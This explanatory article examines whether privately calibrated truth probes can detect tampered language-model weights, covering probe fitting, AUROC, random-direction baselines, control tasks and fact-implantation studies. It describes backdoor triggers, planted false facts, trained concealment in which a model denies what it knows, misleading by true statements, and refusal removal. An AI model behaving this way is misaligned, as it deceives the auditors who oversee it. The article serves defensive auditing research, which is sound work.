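# Privately calibrated belief probes and the detection of adversarially altered weights

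## What is a probe for belief, and what can be done to a model's weights?

A belief probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and returns a score for whether the model treats that sentence as true. Researchers use such probes to study how models represent facts and to find cases where a model's output doesn't match the information inside it. A probe is privately calibrated if the person who fits it hides the example sentences and settings from whoever supplied the model. This secrecy is a security measure, because language models are distributed as files of numbers that may have been handled by people the recipient has no reason to trust.

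Suppose that an auditor has received such a file from a stranger, who describes it as a well-known open model with some extra training for customer service. The auditor can run the model and inspect every number in it, and also has the trusted base model, which the auditor knows is unaltered. Comparing the two files would show that they differ, which the stranger has already admitted. Questioning the model helps only as far as its answers are honest. Under the proposal, the auditor privately fits a probe for truth, using sentences, settings and random seeds that the stranger does not know, and compares its scores on the received model with its scores on the trusted base model. Since the stranger could not prepare the weights for that probe, unexpected scores should expose an alteration that does not show in the model's answers.

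No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure at once. Researchers have tested its parts, beginning with the probe.

### Weights and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. In training, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. After training, the weights stay the same, whatever text the model processes, until somebody retrains the model or edits them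 directly.

Activations differ from text to text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. The layer then adds its output to the list it received instead of replacing it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote this kind of step as x → x + r(x) for an image classifier with the same additive design, where r(x) is the layer's contribution. In language models, the running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token.

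Researchers must choose which layer and which token to record. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot reflect the word "round". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, therefore recorded activations at the last word, at three late layers of a 60-layer model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and a matching prompt in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", making the statement true. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying activations from the end of the statement moved the answer strongly, and they chose to record the closing full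 stop at layer 15.

### Building a truth probe

The auditor starts by collecting statements that are indisputably true or false and labelling each one. Marks and Tegmark's datasets include statements about which country a city is in, how two numbers compare, and what a Spanish word means. They also include negated versions, such as the true statement that "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". The auditor runs each statement through the model and records the model's activation at the chosen layer and token. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the auditor looks for a direction in that space that separates the true statements from the false ones.

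The simplest way to fit the direction is to subtract one average from the other:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

The score of a new activation x is the dot product w·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A natural threshold is the score of the midpoint of the two averages.

For example, if activations have two dimensions, true statements average (2, 1), and false ones average (0, 1), then w = (2, 0), the halfway point is (1, 1), and the threshold is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. A new statement whose activation is (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, which is above 2, so the probe classifies it as true. Its second coordinate is far from both averages, but this doesn't affect the score because the averages are the same in that coordinate.

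Logistic regression, the most common alternative, finds the direction and threshold that make the labels of the fitting examples most probable, rather than computing the averages. It therefore accounts for how the points spread around their averages. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data and the same spread in both groups, logistic regression gives the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the two coordinates tend to rise together among statements of the same truth value, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.8, that direction is proportional to (5, −4) in the example. The halfway point now scores 1 and the statement at (1.5, 3) scores 7.5 − 12 = −4.5, so the probe classifies the statement as false. The reversal makes sense because, with a second coordinate of 3, a typical true statement would have a first coordinate of 3.6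 and a typical false one 1.6.

So two reasonable probes fitted on the same data can disagree about a statement. The tilted direction classifies new statements better when they are of the same kind as the fitting examples. Other kinds of statements may lack the correlation that justified the tilt, so Marks and Tegmark kept the plain difference in means for those. They found the two methods about equally accurate on the larger models.

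The last step is to test the probe on new statements, and the test should be hard. Marks and Tegmark held back a fifth of each data set, but they also tested each probe on subjects absent from its training data. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes fitted only on number comparisons, in both "larger than" and "smaller than" form, classified the Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy. A probe that detected only the vocabulary of arithmetic could not do that. A probe's accuracy should still be compared with that of randomly drawn directions, because these can also separate true from false statements in some data sets.

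### AUROC, false alarms and two senses of "calibration"

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose three true statements score 3, 2.5 and 1, and two false ones score 1.5 and 0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so its scores still carry information about which statements are true.

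The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that score above the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 2 gives a rate of zero because neither false statement scores above it, but it misses the true statement that scored 1. A threshold just under 1 would catch all three true statements, but it would also classify one of the two false statements as true.

An auditor classifies whole models rather than individual statements. A positive is an altered model, and a false positive is a clean model flagged as altered. If 10 models in 1,000 carry a hidden alteration, a test that catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will also flag about ten clean models, so about half its alarms will be wrong. A high AUROC for sorting statements inside one model does not directly measure the false-positive rate across models.

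AUROC can also stay high while a fixed threshold fails. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe fitted on plain text to statements in a chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, so the probe's direction had carried over. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated true statements from false ones correctly.

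"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, a forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about four in five of the statements given 0.8 turn out true. Levinstein and Herrmann drew calibration curves for their probes in this sense. In engineering, calibrating an instrument means adjusting it against known cases. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used the word in a similar way for moving a threshold until half of a model's answers were "yes", which raised accuracy by about 5 per cent on average. Private calibration is closer to the engineering sense and means fitting the direction, the layer and the threshold on labelled examples that the supplier of the weights has not seen.

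### Early history

Linear probes began in image recognition. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and measured how well that layer's features alone predicted what was in the picture. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe measures the model without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. They also warned that a probe with very many features may overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

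Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then fits a direction that gives the two versions consistent and confident probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to one, and the second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. Across five models and ten data sets, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs after threshold balancing. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to auditing, they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. In the model UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the probe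 went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the misleading text had changed the answers without removing the information the probe used.

Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that such results were fragile. When they ran contrast-consistent search on simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The probe at the last layer had satisfied its objective by detecting the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

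Probes fitted on labels did little better. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. It classified scientific facts with about 82 per cent accuracy, but negated facts with around 40 per cent, well below chance. Adding other negated sentences to the fitting examples raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

*The Geometry of Truth* was in part a response to this. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the earlier probes had tracked something like close association. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", a model gives "France" the highest probability among countries, so the likely way to complete a negated sentence can be false. Fitting probes on statements together with their opposites reduced the problem and improved performance on new topics. Marks and Tegmark also found that the larger models, at least, represented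 truth as more than likelihood. A probe fitted on likely and unlikely text with no facts in it did worse than chance on data where likelihood and truth were negatively correlated.

It is less clear why a network trained only to predict text should separate true from false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false near false, then tracking truth helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

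### Output, encoding and belief

It is easy to confuse what a model outputs, what its activations encode, and what it believes. A model may output that Canberra is not the capital of Australia even when its activations on the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" fall among those of true sentences. A truth probe measures where the activations fall. Levinstein and Herrmann have several doubts about whether a model with such activations therefore believes the sentence.

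Their main doubt is whether a probe tracks truth or some other property that coincides with it. Fitting a probe requires statements with uncontroversial labels, and among such statements the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracked any of these properties would pass the same tests. Marks and Tegmark concede that this applies to their own probes. The problem matters to an auditor because, if a stranger plants a falsehood in the weights, the model may begin to treat it as true while still representing it as something most people reject. A probe that tracked common opinion would then miss the change.

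The other doubt is that a probe's output may not be the model's own judgment. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. His forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe fitted on correct labels will use any information that helps reproduce the labels, whether or not the model uses that information in the same way.

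Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a system built to predict the next token has no concern with truth. They reply that a system can track truth as a means to another goal, just as an investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies. Whether models do this is, in their view, largely an empirical question. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know, coherent under negation and rewording, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

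A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe finds, so Marks and Tegmark tested this by intervention. They added the direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer shifted, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52. The difference-in-means result is good evidence that the model uses what the direction captures, but weaker evidence that the direction captures truth. A direction fitted on merely likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test, and likelihood and truth nearly coincide in the test's sentences.

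Coherence and uniformity hold less consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models have no consistent truth direction and that the direction is stronger in more capable models. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that putting irrelevant sentences before a statement often changed its score. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), two of three truth classifiers sometimes gave low probabilities to both a claim about sentience and its negation. Studies that look only at outputs give more support for attributing beliefs to models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which compares what models state under pressure with what they answer otherwise, reports that larger models more often answer related questions consistently. Smolin and Wilder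 (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief helps to predict how highly capable models respond to new prompts. Neither study links belief to a direction in activation space.

For auditing, whether a probe measures "belief" matters less than whether its score changes when somebody alters the relevant information in the weights and stays the same otherwise. A probe could do this without meeting every standard for belief, and one that met most of those standards could still fail to detect the alteration.

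### Four kinds of alteration

People change a model's weights for many ordinary reasons. A benign fine-tune, which is a version trained further for a harmless purpose, may differ from its base model in every layer. The changes that would worry an auditor fall into four kinds.

Someone may alter a model's weights to change facts, so that it places a city in the wrong country or gives a false date, even when the question is reworded. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early study of detecting and updating what models treat as true, checked whether such updates also disturb unrelated facts. If a truth probe follows the facts stored in the weights, the planted statement should score as true in the altered model and as false in the trusted base model. The auditor can notice the change only if they happen to test that fact or another one it disturbed.

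In trained concealment, further training leads a model to deny knowing something or to give wrong answers about it, although its activations may still encode the right answer. Truth probes look best suited to this case because the evidence lies in a gap between the model's output and its activations. However, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead with statements that are not false, which a probe for falsehood would not be expected to detect.

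A triggered behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or meets some other condition. The altered model may behave the same as the base model on all other text. An auditor who does not know the trigger will probably fit and test the probe on sentences that do not trigger the behaviour, and the activations on those sentences may look normal.

The last kind of alteration removes refusals. Developers train many models to decline requests for dangerous help, and a later change to the weights can undo that training. The resulting model may retain all its factual knowledge and answer with complete honesty. It differs in which requests it fulfils, and there is no obvious reason why a probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones would respond to that difference.

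## How do we know that a probe beats a random direction?

Suppose an auditor fits a truth probe to a received model and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. A random direction, with no fitting, can also reach 0.79 if the activations of true and false statements lie far enough apart. The auditor therefore can't interpret the probe's score without knowing how well random directions do on the same model and statements.

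### Why 0.5 is the wrong bar

A direction turns each activation into a single score. Assume that the scores of true statements and the scores of false ones both follow a normal distribution, with different averages but the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). Now take a random true statement and a random false one, and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The result has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. AUROC is the chance that this result is positive, so

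AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A d′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

The formula is only approximate for real scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured d′ and AUROC along two directions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The d′ values were 1.72 and 2.28, for which the formula gives AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.95. The measured AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.964.

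A random direction's d′ depends on two things. Let D be the d′ along the best possible direction, and let k be the number of dimensions over which the activations really vary, with equal variance in each. A random direction separates the classes by D times the cosine of its angle to the best direction. Across k perpendicular directions the squares of these cosines add up to 1, so a squared cosine is 1/k on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√k. A typical random direction therefore has

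d′ ≈ D/√k

The number k can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. An activation may have 4,096 coordinates, but if nearly all the variation falls along 50 combinations of them, only those 50 affect a random direction's score.

The table works this out for D = 8, where the best direction separates true from false almost perfectly. The values of D and k are illustrative and do not come from a real model. Each direction's sign is set so that its AUROC is at least 0.5, and the last column gives the median result for the best of 100 random directions.

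| Dimensions of real variation (k) | Typical d′ | Typical AUROC | Best AUROC among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

So a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 would far outperform random directions in a model with k = 4,096 but would be ordinary among them in one with k = 50. The auditor doesn't know k beforehand, and k can differ between layers and between sets of statements.

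A small test set also slightly raises the score a probe needs to beat a random direction. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the AUROC of a direction that carries no information varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the auditor reverses every direction that scores below 0.5, these uninformative directions will average about 0.55.

Random directions have done well in practice too. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) re-examined contrast-consistent search, the method Burns and colleagues used to look for a truth direction without labels. He tested probes left at their random starting values, and on some easy data sets their accuracy averaged 75 per cent. The method cannot distinguish a probe that gets every answer right from one that gets every answer wrong, so its evaluation swaps all the answers when accuracy is below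 50 per cent. Roger's untrained probes were evaluated the same way, but swapping alone would add only a few points on a test of a hundred questions. Most of the 25 points above chance must therefore reflect real information in the activations.

The formula suggests why. If the activations of UnifiedQA, one of Roger's two models, varied equally in all 1,024 coordinates, a typical random direction would classify about 52 per cent of statements correctly even where the best direction managed 95 per cent. An average of 75 per cent means that the difference between true and false statements was one of the larger sources of variation in those activations. Roger had also limited his tests to data sets on which a probe fitted with labels reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, which favours data sets where that difference is large.

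Collin Burns replied in the comments that the trained probes were still much better. Going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and data sets, and recalled an earlier check in which they had scored close to chance. Both results are plausible, since D and k vary so much from case to case. Roger concluded that researchers should compare their probes with random probes rather than with 50 per cent accuracy.

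### Running the comparison

The auditor first estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. To draw a random direction, the auditor multiplies a vector z of independent standard normal numbers by a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ. The resulting direction w = Lz tends to point where the activations vary most. A difference-in-means probe has the same tendency because it is computed from activations, so directions spread evenly over all coordinates could be an unfairly weak baseline.

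The covariance should describe the spread within each class, so the auditor should subtract the average true activation from the true activations and do the same for the false ones. If the auditor pools the two classes instead, the difference between true and false counts as ordinary variation, and the random directions tend to point towards the direction under test. In the example with 50 dimensions, this mistake would raise the typical random AUROC from 0.79 to over 0.99, making an excellent probe look no better than a random direction.

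Next, for every random draw, the auditor repeats the choices that went into the probe. If the probe's layer is the best of 32 on a set of validation statements, then each draw consists of 32 random directions, one for each layer, and the auditor keeps the one that does best on the same statements. A fitted probe gets its sign from the labelled fitting examples, so each random direction should get its sign from those examples too. If the auditor allows the probe to be reversed after seeing the test results, they should allow the same for each random direction.

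The auditor then scores the probe and all M draws on the same held-out statements, counts the draws that do at least as well as the probe, and computes

p = (1 + number at least as good)/(M + 1)

If the probe were no better than a random direction, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all M + 1 candidates. The p-value is the chance that it would then rank at least as high as it did. The 1 in the numerator counts the probe itself. Without it, p would be zero whenever no random direction matched the probe, and M random directions can't justify that much certainty. If M is 999 and four random directions do at least as well as the probe, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The smallest possible value is 1/(M + 1), which is 0.04 for 24 random directions and about 0.007 for the 150 used in one study of deliberately concealed knowledge.

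A probe can have a small p but only a small advantage over random directions. With k = 50, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could beat all of 100 random directions even if the best of them reached 0.98. The auditor should report the gap in AUROC along with p.

Comparisons go wrong most easily in the choice of layer. Suppose a probe carries no information at any of 32 layers, and the auditor picks the layer where it scores best on the test statements, then draws random directions at that layer only. At each layer, the probe has a 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top 5 per cent of random directions. If the layers were independent, its chance of doing so at one or more of them would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be many times the 5 per cent false-positive rate the auditor assumes.

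Choosing a probe's layer on the same examples used to score it can inflate the score, by an amount that varies. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer separately within each round of testing, without using the held-out examples. This changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.001, and all 30 rounds chose layer 18 in their smallest model. *Probing is not enough: a validity audit for any probe*, a 2026 forum post, picked the best of five layers using the same held-out measure it reported, and acknowledges that the resulting 0.967 is slightly optimistic. The best few layers scored between 0.95 and 0.967, so the bias was probably small there. Results will depend more on how the layer is chosen when the signal is weak, as it may well be in a model whose supplier tried to hide something.

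### What other controls rule out

A random direction involves no fitting, so it can't reveal faults in the fitting procedure. To check for those, researchers shuffle the "true" and "false" labels among the examples, fit a new probe in exactly the same way, and test it. If the new probe still does well, there is an error somewhere, such as test examples that have leaked into the fitting set. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this control for probes that detect whether somebody has tampered with a model's activations during a run. The probes were right 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75.0 per cent in another, and none of 200 refits with shuffled labels reached those values. The formula above gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

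For a difference-in-means probe, shuffling labels is close to drawing random directions. The average activations of two randomly chosen groups of statements differ only by chance, and these differences are largest where the activations vary most. About half of the resulting directions point the wrong way, so their AUROCs average around 0.5 even if many are near 0.2 or 0.8. The auditor should therefore look at the whole spread of the shuffled AUROCs, not just their average.

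Shuffling the labels also destroys patterns that a probe might exploit without detecting truth. If every sentence about Paris in the data happens to be true, a probe can succeed by recognising Paris, and a comparison with shuffled labels will not expose this because shuffling breaks the link between the city and the label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

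A linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorised most of the answers. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

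Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). They suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify individual words there. An auditor who chooses a truth probe's layer by accuracy alone could similarly end up with the layer where city names are easiest to recognise.

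Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but objects that fixed random tags make an unnatural task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts to obtain the tags from the model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the baseline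 for a probe's performance. It says that if selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features.

For a truth probe, a control task could give each city a random label that stays the same in every sentence about that city. This only works if cities recur, because otherwise memorised labels don't help on new sentences and the control becomes ordinary shuffling. A more flexible approach is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict which would let the model recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The paper therefore also fitted control probes on labels shuffled only among activations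 from the same position. The real probes beat these in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could similarly shuffle labels within each topic or sentence pattern, to test whether a truth probe does more than detect these.

Another objection is that a probe may tell statements apart by their words alone. An untrained network can be used to test this. It has the usual architecture but random weights, so it has learned no facts, but its activations still depend on the words in the input. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the probe's success does not depend on anything learned in training. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which this comparison separated trained networks from random ones better when the fitting set was small, presumably because a probe with plenty of examples can learn a task from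 word identity alone.

The hardest control for a probe to beat is often a classifier that uses only the text. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B work in a small file system whose files were locked or unlocked, and fitted linear probes to its activations to classify each lock's current state. The probes averaged 79.1 per cent accuracy, corrected for unequal class sizes, while probes fitted on shuffled labels got 49.0 per cent. A classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text reached 77.5 per cent, and repeating the last lock state the text had given for each file reached 76.0 per cent. The probes' lead over the word-frequency classifier was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with shuffled labels showed that the activations contained information about the locks, but nearly all of it was also available from the text.

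Villuri and colleagues found the same thing when language models wrote their own answers. They had models write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises, then used a probe on the activations to predict whether the written conclusion was correct. Their baseline used ten surface features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. When correctness was judged by keyword matching, the features reached an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two other language models judged correctness instead, the features did clearly better in the 4-billion-parameter model, by 0.947 to 0.818 under a strict standard and 0.970 to 0.837 under a lenient one. Adding the activations to the features gave no improvement. This is because the models usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

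Probes sometimes detect information that text-only baselines miss. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them made false by a single edit, and asked whether each one followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answers did not separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a separate text encoder.

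However, most of the information the probe detected was also in the model's output probabilities. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the size of the difference alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The probe's advantage over this measure was 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and fell to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. An auditor who has the weights can easily compute output probabilities, and should include them among the baselines before concluding that a model contains information that its outputs don't reveal.

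### A signal, but which one?

A probe that beats random directions has found a signal, but not necessarily the intended one. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe fitted to detect whether a model treats itself as being monitored, which reached an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, so the probe had been detecting the tag. These are one person's own tests, but they show that a probe can far outperform nearly every random direction and still be useless for its purpose. In an audit, a probe might similarly detect a phrase that occurs mostly in the true sentences.

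In the lock experiment, the system sometimes announced that a file's lock had been switched without stating the new position, so the last position given in the text could be out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi refitted their probes and tested them separately on up-to-date and outdated files. In Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.94 across layers when the written position was still correct, and between 0.54 and 0.61 when it was not. In the early layers of a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, it fell well below 0.5 on outdated files, which means that those probes were detecting the written position instead of the real one. This was visible only in test cases where the two positions disagreed, so comparing the probes with random directions on all files together would not have revealed it.

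Villuri and colleagues separated two signals in a similar way, by removing the premises from the input. The probe's AUROC dropped from 0.962 to 0.817. It should have dropped to 0.5 if the probe measured only whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so much of the original score came from how plausible the conclusions were by themselves. Plausibility helped little when the false version used the same words with the roles exchanged. In those cases, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The distinction matters to an auditor because a planted falsehood may be written to sound plausible.

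Several directions may also carry the same signal. Roger ran contrast-consistent search 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. In UnifiedQA, with all data sets combined, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. But when he removed the difference between the average true and the average false activation, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, so the 20 directions must all have depended partly on that difference. Burns replied that 20 directions would be equivalent for his purposes if they classified the same statements as true. That may not be enough for an auditor, since directions that agree on an unaltered model could disagree after somebody changes the weights.

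Interventions can help narrow down what a direction captures if the researcher decides in advance what would count as success. Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether adding a probe's direction to Qwen3-8B's activations would make the model more likely to answer that a particular file was locked. This measured steering, or whether a direction changes the model's answers, rather than how well the direction classifies activations. Before running the test, they set two conditions for success. The direction had to shift the answer about the chosen file more than any of 24 random directions did, and more than the probe directions for other files did. It also had to shift the answers about the other files by less than half as much.

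None of the 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe met both conditions. Four would have passed if beating all 24 random directions had been the only requirement, but in those four the probe's direction moved the answers about other files 0.68 to 1.23 times as much as the answer about the chosen file. A direction with no special effect would beat 24 random ones 4 per cent of the time, so we would expect one or two such results in 36 attempts by chance. The test covered only one model and one position in the text, so it does not rule out a specific effect in other models or at other positions.

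In the same experiments, directions that classified well did not always affect the output. A random direction sometimes classified the lock's state well above chance in late layers. A logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, yet copying activations along its direction from one run to another transferred at most 2 per cent of the effect on the model's answer. The difference in means classified slightly worse but transferred most of the effect, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found for truth. An auditor who picks the probe with the highest AUROC may therefore choose a direction that hardly affects the model's answer. Even if a probe does measure truth and its score changes between the trusted base model and the received one, the auditor still needs benign fine-tunes as controls, since harmless training may change the score too.

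## Does a truth probe follow the facts stored in the weights?

Suppose a supplier has trained a model to treat 450 °F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, when most recipes give 350 °F. An auditor who doesn't know this runs a truth probe on the sentence "Most cakes bake at 450 °F". The probe should classify the sentence as true if it tracks the model's belief, and as false if it tracks the world. But a probe receives only the model's activations, so it can classify the sentence as false only if those activations still contain some trace of the right temperature, or of the training that planted the wrong one.

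A faithful belief probe can't flag a planted fact by itself, because it scores the planted sentence as true, just like thousands of sentences that really are true. The auditor also needs either the trusted base model or a list of facts established independently of the model. Checking against the list will also turn up mistakes the model picked up in its original training. Comparing the received model with the base model removes these mistakes, since both models make them, but a benign fine-tune on recent news will change some scores too. The most suspicious statements are those that the list marks as false, the base model scores as false, and the received model scores as true.

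Either way, the auditor still has to test a fact that changed. If the auditor tests a random share f of all the facts a model might know, and the alteration changed m of them, the chance of testing at least one changed fact is

1 − (1 − f)^m

The chance of detecting a planted fact depends heavily on how many related facts it disturbs. With f at 1 per cent, an alteration confined to a single fact has a 1 per cent chance of being detected. If it also disturbs 99 related facts, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

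A model that believes a planted fact will usually state it when asked, so the probe is worth adding only if it detects changes that comparing the two models' answers would miss.

### Planted facts that read as true

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a false fact can be implanted in a model. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They described each fact in several paragraphs about a world where it is true, including background and consequences, because a single sentence would leave too much unexplained. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model needs an explanation of why a year on Earth is still the same length.

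The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model further on the mixture. The second method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to an object, such as cake baking to 350 °F. The third puts a persuasive text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers used a language model to help write 20 such prompts per fact and kept the most effective.

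Document training changed the models' behaviour most thoroughly. A model trained on the cake fact used 450 °F when writing code for a smart oven, and allowed for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling such models that they had just received false training, and should answer from first principles, lowered their belief only slightly. Most also held their position through four rounds of debate with a second model. Prompted models used the false facts too, but often gave them up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

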